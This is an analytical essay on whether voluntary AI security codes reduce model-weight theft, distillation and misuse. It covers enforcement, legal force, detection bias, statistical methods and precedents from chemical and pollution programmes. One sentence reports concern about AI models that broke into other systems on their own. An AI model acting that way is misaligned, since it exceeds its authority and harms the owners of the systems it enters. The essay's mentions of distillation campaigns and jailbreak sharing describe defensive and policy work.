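Defenders of voluntary codes reply that companies respond to more than fines. King and Lenox describe several informal pressures, including the embarrassment of lagging in front of other chief executives. Members of Responsible Care held quarterly regional meetings where the heads of leading companies pressed the others to comply. Codes also spread know-how to companies that want to improve. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks works this way, and a lab doesn't need the threat of punishment to use a warning about an attack.

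It also helps that there are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers, whereas about 180 companies belonged to the chemical association in the 1990s. In a large industry, each company can hope that nobody will notice if it does nothing, but in a small one, a few leaders may value the shared reputation enough to carry more than their share of the cost.

The strongest example of self-regulation is the nuclear power industry, whose companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox report another scholar's judgement that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents, but they note that it had unusual advantages. Regulation limited competition among the companies, and the federal nuclear regulator backed the code. Twice the institute passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI companies compete fiercely, and no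 agency in the United States can shut down a lab in response to complaints from its peers.

Customers can sometimes act as a regulator, as the British government does when it requires Cyber Essentials for a contract. Banks and government departments that buy access to AI models could make similar demands, and insurers could charge more to labs that refuse. King takes a middle position in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article from the Tuck School of Business. He finds that effective programmes have impartial compliance checks and rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The practical disagreement with the sceptics is then about how much outside pressure AI companies feel.

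### The legal force of AI promises

A lab can sometimes escape a promise by rewriting it. In 2024 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models become, was among the most specific in the industry. For models above a certain level of danger, the policy aimed for security such that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights", as quoted in a primer by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The company also committed to pausing development or release if necessary to keep these promises.

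Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to stop work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is almost exactly what sceptics predict, since Anthropic gave up its most burdensome promise first and did so because of competition. But the change does not show that Anthropic's security got worse. A company can drop such a pledge and still guard its weights as carefully as before, so an evaluator would need evidence about the safeguards themselves.

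The September accord, which President Trump called morally binding, is weaker still as a legal document. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that it "sets forth expectations", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Press accounts mention no penalty for breaking it and no power to expel a signatory, which even the chemical association had. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes a clause that says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Defenders of voluntary codes can point to that clause, and the Carnegie primer likewise treats company commitments as a way to try out rules that regulators might later enforce.

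*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the FTC can already enforce the White House commitments of July 2023 despite their loose wording. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promises a safeguard but never introduces it could be deceiving them.

Deception is hard to show. The International Center for Law & Economics, in comments to the FTC on a separate proposal, notes that liability ordinarily requires a material statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker stores the weights, so a false promise about weight security might not meet that test. A false claim about protection against fraud would be easier to pursue. Specific promises are also easier to enforce than vague ones,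 so a company that fears the FTC has a reason to keep its promises as vague as the 2023 promise to "invest in cybersecurity".

The FTC seems willing to test the idea. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, says the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. At the end of September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency then demanded documents from both companies about security incidents and safeguards, as well as some of their marketing materials. An investigator could compare the two sets to find broken promises. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI a day earlier under consumer protection laws.

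It is too early to count the FTC's probe of Anthropic and OpenAI as a penalty for breaking a code, because the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Much of the concern is also about AI models that broke into other systems on their own, not about theft or misuse.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, under the EU's AI Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must protect them adequately against cyberattack, test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not a company has signed a voluntary code, so parts of the codes now repeat the law for labs that sell in Europe.

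### Penalties for the thief

All these measures put pressure on the lab. Theft also depends on what the thief risks, and for distillation the answer may be very little. Tiwari, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, goes through the legal options in the United States and finds each one incomplete:

- Copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers generally have no protection.
- Trade secret law protects secrets, and a provider sells its model's answers to anyone who pays.
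- A contract binds the customer who accepted the terms, so it may not reach a rival that buys the answers from a middleman.
- The main federal law against hacking requires unauthorised access, and a paying customer has authorisation.

Trade secret law offers the most promising legal option. In *Compulife*, the defendants had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that using a program to gather so many could still be improper. A court might extend this reasoning to someone who sends a chatbot millions of questions. Tiwari doubts that extending it would be simple, because the provider expressly permitted its customer to ask questions.

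Anthropic's allegations of February 2026 are somewhat stronger than Tiwari's typical case, since the company says the accounts were fraudulent. However, the accused labs are in China, and Anthropic says they went through resellers, which is where a contract claim is weakest. Two bills in Congress would penalise foreign distillers, but both were still in committee when Tiwari wrote. Better detection can make distillation slower and more expensive, but for now a distiller who gets caught mostly loses accounts that resellers can replace.

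### Enforcement as a confounder

Suppose that thefts fall in 2027. A sceptic would credit the fines and investigations, and a defender of codes would credit the codes. The evidence might not settle the matter, because so much happened at once:

- In August 2026 the European Commission gained its power to fine.
- In September US security agencies issued a joint warning about distillation by six Chinese companies, and six American companies signed the accord.
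- In October the FTC sent its subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.
- In November nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Declaration.

Laws that take effect around the same time as a voluntary AI security code can make the code's effect hard to isolate. This happened in chemical safety. In 1992, soon after the industry's voluntary code, Responsible Care, began, the federal safety regulator introduced an overlapping rule on preventing chemical accidents. Comparing members' accidents before and after the code began would have mixed the effects of the code and the rule. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could compare members with non-members because both had to obey the rule, and they also controlled for each plant's past inspections and fines.

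An invented example shows what an evaluator needs. Four groups of labs each had 40 incidents last year. This year some of them face a new law, some have signed a code, some have done both and some neither. Their incidents this year are:

| | No new law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Did not sign the code | 40 | 30 |
| Signed the code | 36 | 27 |

The law cuts incidents by a quarter (30 ÷ 40 = 0.75) and the code by a tenth (36 ÷ 40 = 0.90). Together they leave 40 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 27. But if the labs that signed the code were the same labs that faced the law, the evaluator would see only the 40 and the 27. She couldn't tell whether the fall of about a third came from the law, the code or both, and more years of data from the same two groups would not help. She needs at least one group with only one of the measures. If some labs faced the law without signing, she could compare their 30 incidents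 with the 27 and work out that the code cut incidents by a tenth (27 ÷ 30 = 0.90).

Even then, she would not know whether the code works by itself. If companies take a code seriously only when a regulator backs it, as the nuclear example suggests, the group that signed without facing the law would still have 40 incidents, and the other three numbers would stay the same. An evaluator without data on that group might recommend the code to a country with no such law, where it would do nothing.

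Joining a code can change how much enforcement a company faces. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) cites research showing that a company's investments in cheaper pollution control can make regulators less likely to act against it. If inspectors are easier on volunteers, the code's effect on behaviour is mixed with the effect of weaker enforcement. Changes over time can also be mistaken for a code's effect. The paper describes one study that found large pollution cuts from a voluntary EPA programme, and a later one that argued the effect vanished after allowing for such changes.

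For AI labs, the groups in the table are small and partly empty. Most leading developers sell in Europe, so few fall outside its law. The FTC sent its first subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had also signed it but were not among the first to receive one. An evaluator could compare the two sets of companies, but the FTC started with OpenAI and Anthropic after a run of incidents there, and they might well have tightened their security without a subpoena.

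Distillation could offer a cleaner comparison. Both bills in Congress would impose new penalties only on foreign distillers, while the labs' defences would apply equally to foreign and American ones. If either bill passed and distillation then fell among foreign companies but not American ones, the law would be a likelier cause than the defences. Evaluators would first need records of distillation by American companies, and the campaigns Anthropic described in February were all Chinese.

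## Whether thefts and misuse can be counted

Every estimate of what a code achieved, for chemical plants or for AI labs, starts with a count of incidents. People who judge security by its outcomes assume that labs notice a steady share of incidents. Critics reply that AI has no usable counts, because labs fail to notice some thefts, keep others quiet, and choose which cases of misuse to publish. Thefts of model weights may also be so rare that detecting a change would take decades even with a perfect record. The critics are mostly right about weights. Their case is weaker for misuse, because one lab can find hundreds of cases a year, although the labs decide what counts as a case.

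### Known thefts of weights and secrets

At least two leaks of model weights are publicly known. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model made by the French developer Mistral. Both companies had already shared the files, so neither leak required a break-in. No leading developer appears to have confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of a model it kept closed.

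Congress does not seem to know much more. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters article, that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at the companies' weights. The companies did not immediately comment. Alper notes that few thefts of weights have come to light.

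A short or empty record of thefts is weak evidence that few have happened. The Financial Times found in December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Defences at that level are not expected to stop the hacking units of major states, which are also the thieves most likely to copy a file without leaving a trace. The most serious thefts are therefore the least likely to be recorded.

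The record for trade secrets is longer and comes mainly from the courts. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He had copied them over about a year. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* adds that OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that employees took confidential files to new jobs, and that xAI has made a similar claim. A case enters this record only if the company notices the loss and either a prosecutor brings charges or the company accepts the publicity of a lawsuit.

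A well-documented case can still be hard to classify. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that someone had installed it about two days earlier, and that security staff found a second recorder in an engineer's unattended bag on 5 October. Federal agents arrested the engineer four days later. Atkins (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, describes him as a former member of the company's product team.

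Prosecutors have charged the engineer with intercepting conversations. His lawyer stressed to reporters that they had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. A count of alleged spying on AI labs would therefore include the case, but a count of trade secret prosecutions would not. The published allegations also do not establish that the device captured anything valuable, so the case could be a theft or only an attempt.

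Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, told Mint, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Taken literally, that is a detection rate of one in seven. He gave no data, but nobody has published a better figure for AI labs.

An evaluator also has to decide whose losses to include. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches at Lightning AI and Fireworks, which supply computing services to other AI companies. The Fireworks breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. A thief can learn a lot from such suppliers without breaching a leading lab, but a count of thefts from the labs that signed a code would omit these breaches.

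### What labs publish about misuse

The labs' own threat reports are the richest public source on misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and biology. The company warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Readers can learn how criminals work from these cases, but not how common each crime is.

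Counting the cases in successive reports can produce a false trend. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) contains ten cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, lists eight entries under case studies, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers two groups of accounts. The last report is devoted to a single theme, so the 80% fall over the year is not evidence that misuse declined. A running total is a little better, though it leaves out any network that OpenAI disrupted without reporting. In its October 2025 update, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI counted over 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

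A more complete set of cases comes from Anthropic, which analysed 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found these accounts, so the set excludes any that went undetected.

In biology, even a careful investigator may not be able to tell whether a case is misuse. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have been used for either medicine or weapons. Anthropic's September report describes five biological cases and does not claim that the scientists meant harm. In two of the five, the company banned the accounts for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. A tally of bans by reason would therefore count these two cases as location violations and would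 not show that they involved toxins.

As with the distillation campaigns, the total depends on what the evaluator counts. Anthropic found that a Chinese company had used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps whose customers thought they were talking to people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users. An evaluator could count one operation, more than 20 apps or at least 25,000 victims. The evaluator must also decide whether an offender's return is a second incident. When Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the operator was back within days.

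The distillation figures look more precise because Anthropic counts exchanges, but it counted them over different periods. The daily averages in the table below assume that "between May and July" means all 92 days of those months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
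| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Neither ranking is reliable, because those 14 days may have been DeepSeek's busiest of the year. The counts also depend on how an exchange is defined. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the step in which Zhipu cleaned up Claude's extracted reasoning, but attributed over 3 million to the company in all. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so assigning each exchange to a company takes judgement.

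SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such figures are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. SCSP also found that the headline total for an earlier set of campaigns, 44.8 million exchanges, was lower than the sum of the four companies' figures, 45.35 million. The gap probably comes from rounding, since Anthropic had described three of the campaigns together as "over 16 million" exchanges, and their separate figures add up to 16.55 million.

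The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of harm. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have had a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The millions attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could have made a real difference, depending on how skilfully the companies used the answers. The number of exchanges also rises and falls with the market for AI models, which a later section covers.

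### What the labs cannot see

A lab can report only the misuse that passes through its own systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on a private computer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that it is much harder to see what people do with such models. Some customers of closed models also have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep the content of their requests. The virologists' platform used such a service to hide its requests.

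Other criminals work through someone else's account. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes attackers who look for poorly protected AI services and use them to plan break-ins. The owner pays, and the attackers avoid the account bans a provider would impose. Any record of this misuse would point first to the victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some operators use several companies' models at different stages, so each lab may see only a harmless-looking part of the work.

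Public incident databases fill few of these gaps. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, but its editors decide what to accept and rely largely on press reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both therefore miss thefts that victims keep quiet, and greater press interest in AI will make a year look more dangerous.

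### How better security can raise the count

Many security practices raise the detection rate, the share of incidents that someone notices and records. The number of recorded incidents depends on that rate as well as on the real number:

recorded incidents = true incidents × detection rate

In an invented example, a group of labs has 100 incidents a year and detects 30% of them. The labs then introduce monitoring that deters some thieves and catches more of the rest. True incidents fall to 60, and the detection rate rises to 60%:

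before: 100 × 0.30 = 30

after: 60 × 0.60 = 36

Incidents have fallen by 40%, from 100 to 60, but recorded incidents have risen by 20%, from 30 to 36, because detection has improved from 30% to 60%. Recorded incidents would have stayed at 30 if detection had risen only to 50%, and any greater improvement makes a successful practice look harmful. The same error can make a harmful change look successful. If the labs had instead dismissed half their security staff, so that incidents rose to 120 and detection fell to 15%, they would have recorded 18 incidents and could have announced a 40% improvement.

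Comparing signatories of a code with non-signatories does not solve this problem, because the code changes detection only among signatories. If non-signatories recorded 30 incidents in both years, difference-in-differences would still wrongly show a 20% increase. Romanosky and colleagues avoided the problem by counting victims' complaints instead of reported breaches.

The bias is likely to be worst for practices in the codes that reveal more incidents, such as insider threat programmes, logging and bounties for outsiders. Measures that only block thieves, such as a limit on how much data can leave a machine, have less effect on detection. An evaluator who compared recorded incidents could therefore rank the blocking measures higher even if both kinds prevented the same number of thefts.

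OpenAI's October arrest shows on a small scale how the number of recorded incidents depends on detection. Its staff found one recorder in the conference room, and five days later a search of the bag turned up another. A company that checked neither place would have recorded no incident. The same problem applies to Anthropic's distillation figures, which grew from 16 million exchanges by three companies in its February disclosure to over 151 million by Alibaba alone in its September one. Earlier in the year, alongside the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had strengthened the classifiers that detect such traffic. Distillation probably did increase, but the figures can't show how much of the growth came from better detection.

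An evaluator who knew both detection rates could divide the recorded counts by them to get the true numbers (30 ÷ 0.30 = 100 and 36 ÷ 0.60 = 60). A rate can be estimated by staging mock thefts and counting how many the security team notices. If it notices 15 of 50, the rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 44%. Thirty recorded incidents would then mean between 70 and 160 real ones. Mock thieves are probably easier to catch than a foreign intelligence service, so the true number could be higher.

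### What a record of no thefts proves

Suppose that labs noticed every theft. Evaluators could still learn very little from a short record. If thefts happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is

chance of no thefts = e^(−rate × lab-years)

where one lab-year is one lab observed for one year. With no thefts in 30 lab-years (an invented figure, equal to a dozen labs for two and a half years), the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of an empty record is

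rate = ln(20) ÷ 30 ≈ 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1 a year

The rule of three applies here too, with years in place of attempts. If no thefts are recorded in 30 lab-years, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1 thefts per lab per year, so a dozen labs could still be losing weights more than once a year in total. If the labs would notice only 30% of thefts, the 30 lab-years count as only 9, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33 per lab per year, or about four thefts a year among the dozen labs.

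Showing that a practice reduced the rate is harder. Suppose that it halves thefts from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Each group, with and without the practice, needs approximately

lab-years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 + 0.05) ÷ (0.1 − 0.05)² = 7.84 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 470

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With six labs in each group, the study would take 78 years. If labs noticed only 30% of thefts, both recorded rates would shrink in proportion, and each group would need nearly 1,570 lab-years. Even a practice that prevented 90% of thefts would take about 18 years to confirm with six labs in each group, and the labs, models and thieves would all have changed by then.

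By the same formula, a study of harms that occur ten times as often needs a tenth of the lab-years. At hundreds of cases a year, chance is no longer the main obstacle to measuring misuse, and the evaluator can concentrate on detection and definitions. People often disagree about whether incidents can be counted because the skeptics are thinking of stolen model weights and the others are thinking of fraud or cyberattacks.

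### Near-misses and decoys

Where thefts are rare, a lab can record near-misses (attempts that got part of the way), such as a blocked transfer of a weight file. If each lab had two near-misses a year and a practice halved them (invented figures), the formula gives about 24 lab-years per group, or six labs in each group for four years. But a practice can prevent thefts without reducing near-misses. If a lab adds a final check that stops every thief at the last step, attempts that would have been thefts become near-misses, and the count goes up. Labs could avoid misreading this increase by recording how far each attempt got.

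A decoy is a file, password or server with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. A lab could place files that look like model weights among the real ones. If the lab kept the number and position of the decoys the same for years, the number of intruders detected this way would depend less on how alert the staff were, which would remove some of the detection bias.

Security researchers already use decoys around AI systems. Help Net Security reports that a fake unprotected AI service set up by the security company Symantec received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scans for AI services, attempts to use stolen passkeys for paid accounts, or searches for exposed settings files. This count reflects how many attackers are looking, and an automated scanner can send thousands of requests in an hour, so it is of little use for estimating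 successful thefts.

A second trial came closer to measuring theft itself. Between July and November 2026, Dragos, another security company, sent roughly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique web address and fake credentials that nobody else should have seen. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that third parties visited the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos could therefore detect leaks without relying on the services to report them.

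Decoy files would work less well against insiders. An engineer who uses the real weights every day knows where they are and has no reason to open a fake copy.

### Registries and overlapping lists

Companies might report more incidents if they could do so confidentially, through a registry run by a trusted body that published only the totals. A draft bill and a report by the House committee on China both encourage a government-backed centre for sharing warnings about distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Such a centre could also keep the totals. A registry would help count thefts that labs hide, but not those they never notice. Reports would also jump in the first years as labs began to disclose incidents they used to hide, so evaluators would have to wait for reporting to settle before looking for a trend.

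An evaluator who has two lists of the same kind of incident can estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

In an invented example, a lab's own monitoring finds 40 incidents in a year, and an outside source, such as the company that hosts its servers, finds 30. Twelve incidents appear on both lists. The outside source therefore found 12 of the lab's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, its own 30 must be 30% of the total:

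total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither list. Because the counts are small, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from roughly 65 to 130.

The method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. In practice both sources tend to catch clumsy thieves and miss skilled ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate leaves out incidents that neither source could ever detect, and for weight theft those may be the ones that matter. The evaluator must also recognise when two entries describe the same incident, which is difficult if each source has only a few network addresses for an attacker.

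Voluntary codes can break the independence of the two lists. Suppose the lab and the outside source sign an agreement to share warnings, and each starts to find incidents because the other has pointed them out. If the lists stay the same length but 24 incidents now appear on both, the estimated total falls to 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. The estimate would halve because the agreement had made the lists more alike, even though the number of incidents had not changed. To use the method after signing, an evaluator would have to ask both sides to log what they found on their own before they read each other's warnings.

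## Whether the code or the timing of its adoption explains a fall

Even if companies could count every theft, and thefts fell after they signed a code, the code might not have caused the fall. Companies choose when to sign, and that choice can create an apparent fall or hide a real one. Safer companies may sign first. Others may sign after an unusually bad year, when their record was about to improve anyway. Some start the security work long before signing and some long after. Companies also tend to adopt several measures at once, so the timing of a fall doesn't show which measure caused it.

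Economists have faced these problems in studies of pollution programmes and minimum wage laws, and they can deal with most of them. But their methods need companies that adopt at different dates, or companies that never adopt, and the AI industry has few of either.

### Safer companies may sign first

Selection into adoption means that the companies that sign a code differ from the others in ways that also affect their incidents. The difference can go in either direction. The dirtier chemical companies joined Responsible Care, whereas the first AI companies to sign the White House commitments were probably better prepared than the rest. Wang and colleagues gave their six highest scores to companies that signed in July 2023, but the seventh July signer, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but its score fits the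 suspicion that signing early did not in itself make companies better at keeping promises.

Difference-in-differences can adjust for a constant gap between signers and non-signers, but not for one that was already widening. A company with a strong security team may improve every year and also find a code easy to sign. Its incidents would then fall faster than other companies' after signing even if the code had no effect, because they were already falling faster before.

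### Signing after a bad year

A hypothetical lab averages 4 incidents a year. One year it has 8 by chance, so its board demands action and the lab signs a code. The next year it has 4 again. Comparing the two years suggests that the code halved the lab's incidents, but the code had no effect, and the number of incidents just returned to its average.

Bad years like this are not rare. If incidents are Poisson counts with an average of 4, the chance of 8 or more in a given year is about 5%. Among a dozen such labs, the chance that at least one has such a year is

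1 − 0.949¹² ≈ 47%

so in about half of all years some lab would have a reason to sign and a good chance of looking better afterwards.

Adding non-signers to the comparison does not help. If they had 4 incidents in both years, the relative effect is still (4 ÷ 8) ÷ (4 ÷ 4) = 0.5. A longer baseline helps. Suppose the lab had 3, 5, 4 and 4 incidents in the four years before the bad one. The five-year average is then 4.8, and the apparent fall shrinks to 17%. Leaving out the bad year gives an average of 4 and no fall.

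But an evaluator who always leaves out the bad year will sometimes be wrong. If attackers had become more skilled and the lab would otherwise have kept having 8 incidents a year, a return to 4 would be a real improvement. The best check is to compare the lab with another that had an equally bad year but did not sign the code. If the other lab's incidents also halved, the code probably did not cause the fall.

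Companies make promises when they look bad. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes firms that went straight to the US Environmental Protection Agency with pledges to improve after an advertisement about polluters featured them prominently.

Governments can create the same problem by inviting the worst performers. In September 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest polluters, chosen by their 2005 emissions, to join a voluntary scheme called Tox-Minus, and 44 joined. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that air emissions fell significantly at the invited plants whether or not they joined. Some plants on any list of one year's top polluters will have had a bad year and would tend to improve anyway. But the agency ignored one-off releases in drawing up its list, and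 one of the researchers' tests started from 2003 instead of 2005. The agency's attention is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the fall. If so, comparing plants that joined with those that declined would miss much of what the scheme achieved, because the invitation changed both groups.

### Starting before the signature, or long after it

Companies often know about a code months before they sign it. Suppose a lab has 40 incidents a year, hears that a code is coming, and starts restricting access to its weights. Incidents fall to 34 in the year before it signs and to 28 in the year after. The lab's precautions cut incidents by 30% (28 ÷ 40 = 0.70), but comparing the year before signing with the year after shows a cut of only 18% (28 ÷ 34 = 0.82).

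Economists call this anticipation. Studies of policies with several adoption dates usually assume that people don't react early, or do so only a limited time in advance, according to *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025). *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) lets the evaluator set how many periods before adoption people may already be reacting. An evaluator who suspected that the lab started work a year early would use the year before that work began, when the lab had 40 incidents, as the baseline and find the full 30% fall. But an older baseline leaves more time for other things to change.

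A company can also start the work long after it signs. The White House commitments on model weights covered only future models. According to Wang and colleagues, the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that signed in July and never trained a model better than GPT-4 would have had no weights to protect under the code. For each signatory, the relevant date is when it first had a model in scope, which may be months or years after signing and which few companies announce.

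The effect of a voluntary programme can also change over time. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of one programme, Strategic Goals, whose members did no better than other firms at first but outperformed them in later years. Members of another, Climate Wise, improved for a year or two and then lost their advantage. An evaluation of both programmes after one year would have favoured Climate Wise, but one after five years might have favoured Strategic Goals.

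### Several measures in the same month

In July 2023, four of the companies that signed the first White House commitments also founded the Frontier Model Forum. If their security improved afterwards, the cause could be the commitments, the Forum's exchange of information, or neither. As with the hypothetical labs that faced a new law and a code together, an evaluator needs some companies that signed the commitments without joining the Forum, or joined without signing. Of the July signatories, only Inflection never joined, and one company is too few for an estimate.

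### The 33/50 programme

Most of these problems affected the 33/50 programme, a pollution programme that economists have argued about since the 1990s. In 1991 the EPA wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies and asked them to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The goals were to reduce national releases by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies joined. The programme resembled the AI codes in several ways. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, note that companies could refuse to join or drop out without penalty, and that they did not have to set numerical targets. Members got certificates, favourable publicity and a chance to learn about cleaner technology.

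According to the EPA, releases had fallen by half by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. The draft paper *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) reports that they fell by 55% between 1988 and 1995, but that only 72% of this fall came after 1991, the year the programme began. If releases in 1988 were 100, they were therefore about 85 in 1991 and 45 in 1995. Companies could still count the earlier reductions towards their goals.

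Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and accounted for firms choosing whether to join. Studies of this kind first estimate how likely each firm was to join from characteristics such as its size and pollution, then use that probability instead of the firm's actual decision to explain its emissions. Khanna and Damon found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993.

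Vidovic and Khanna (2007) disputed this in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (This is Neha Khanna, not Madhu Khanna, who worked with Damon and later with Bi.) They studied firms in 19 industry groups and concluded that the fall between 1991 and 1995 came from an independent trend. The earlier effect disappeared once they allowed for cuts firms had made before the programme and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

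An invented example shows why earlier cuts matter:

| | Two years before launch | Launch | Two years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that joined | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Firms that did not | 100 | 90 | 81 |

After the launch, joiners cut their emissions by 20% and the others by 10%. A study that began at the launch would conclude that joiners' emissions were 11% lower than they would otherwise have been (0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89). But the same calculation for the two years before the launch also gives 0.89, so in this example the programme changed nothing. In Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 data, the real joiners had also cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by more than other firms before the launch, between 1988 and 1990.

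The result also depends on which companies are compared. The table shows how much releases of the 17 chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995 in four comparisons from the 2011 paper, before any statistical adjustment.

| Comparison | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| 368 firms listed on the stock market | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All 7,430 firms in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| 2,034 plants of the listed firms that joined | 46.3% | 42.8% |
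| All 6,811 plants of firms that joined | 52.3% | 39.5% |

Among listed firms, joiners did slightly worse than non-joiners. Among all firms, joiners' releases were 16% lower than if they had fallen at the same rate as non-joiners' releases (58.2 ÷ 69.6 = 0.84). Both comparisons are correct, so supporters and critics of the programme could each cite the one that suits them.

The third comparison is between plants, because a company could join the programme while only some of its plants made their own commitments. Vidovic and Khanna compared committed plants with uncommitted plants of the same companies and found no effect. This avoids comparing different kinds of company, but it could miss a real effect if a company joined and cut pollution everywhere, because its committed and uncommitted plants would improve together.

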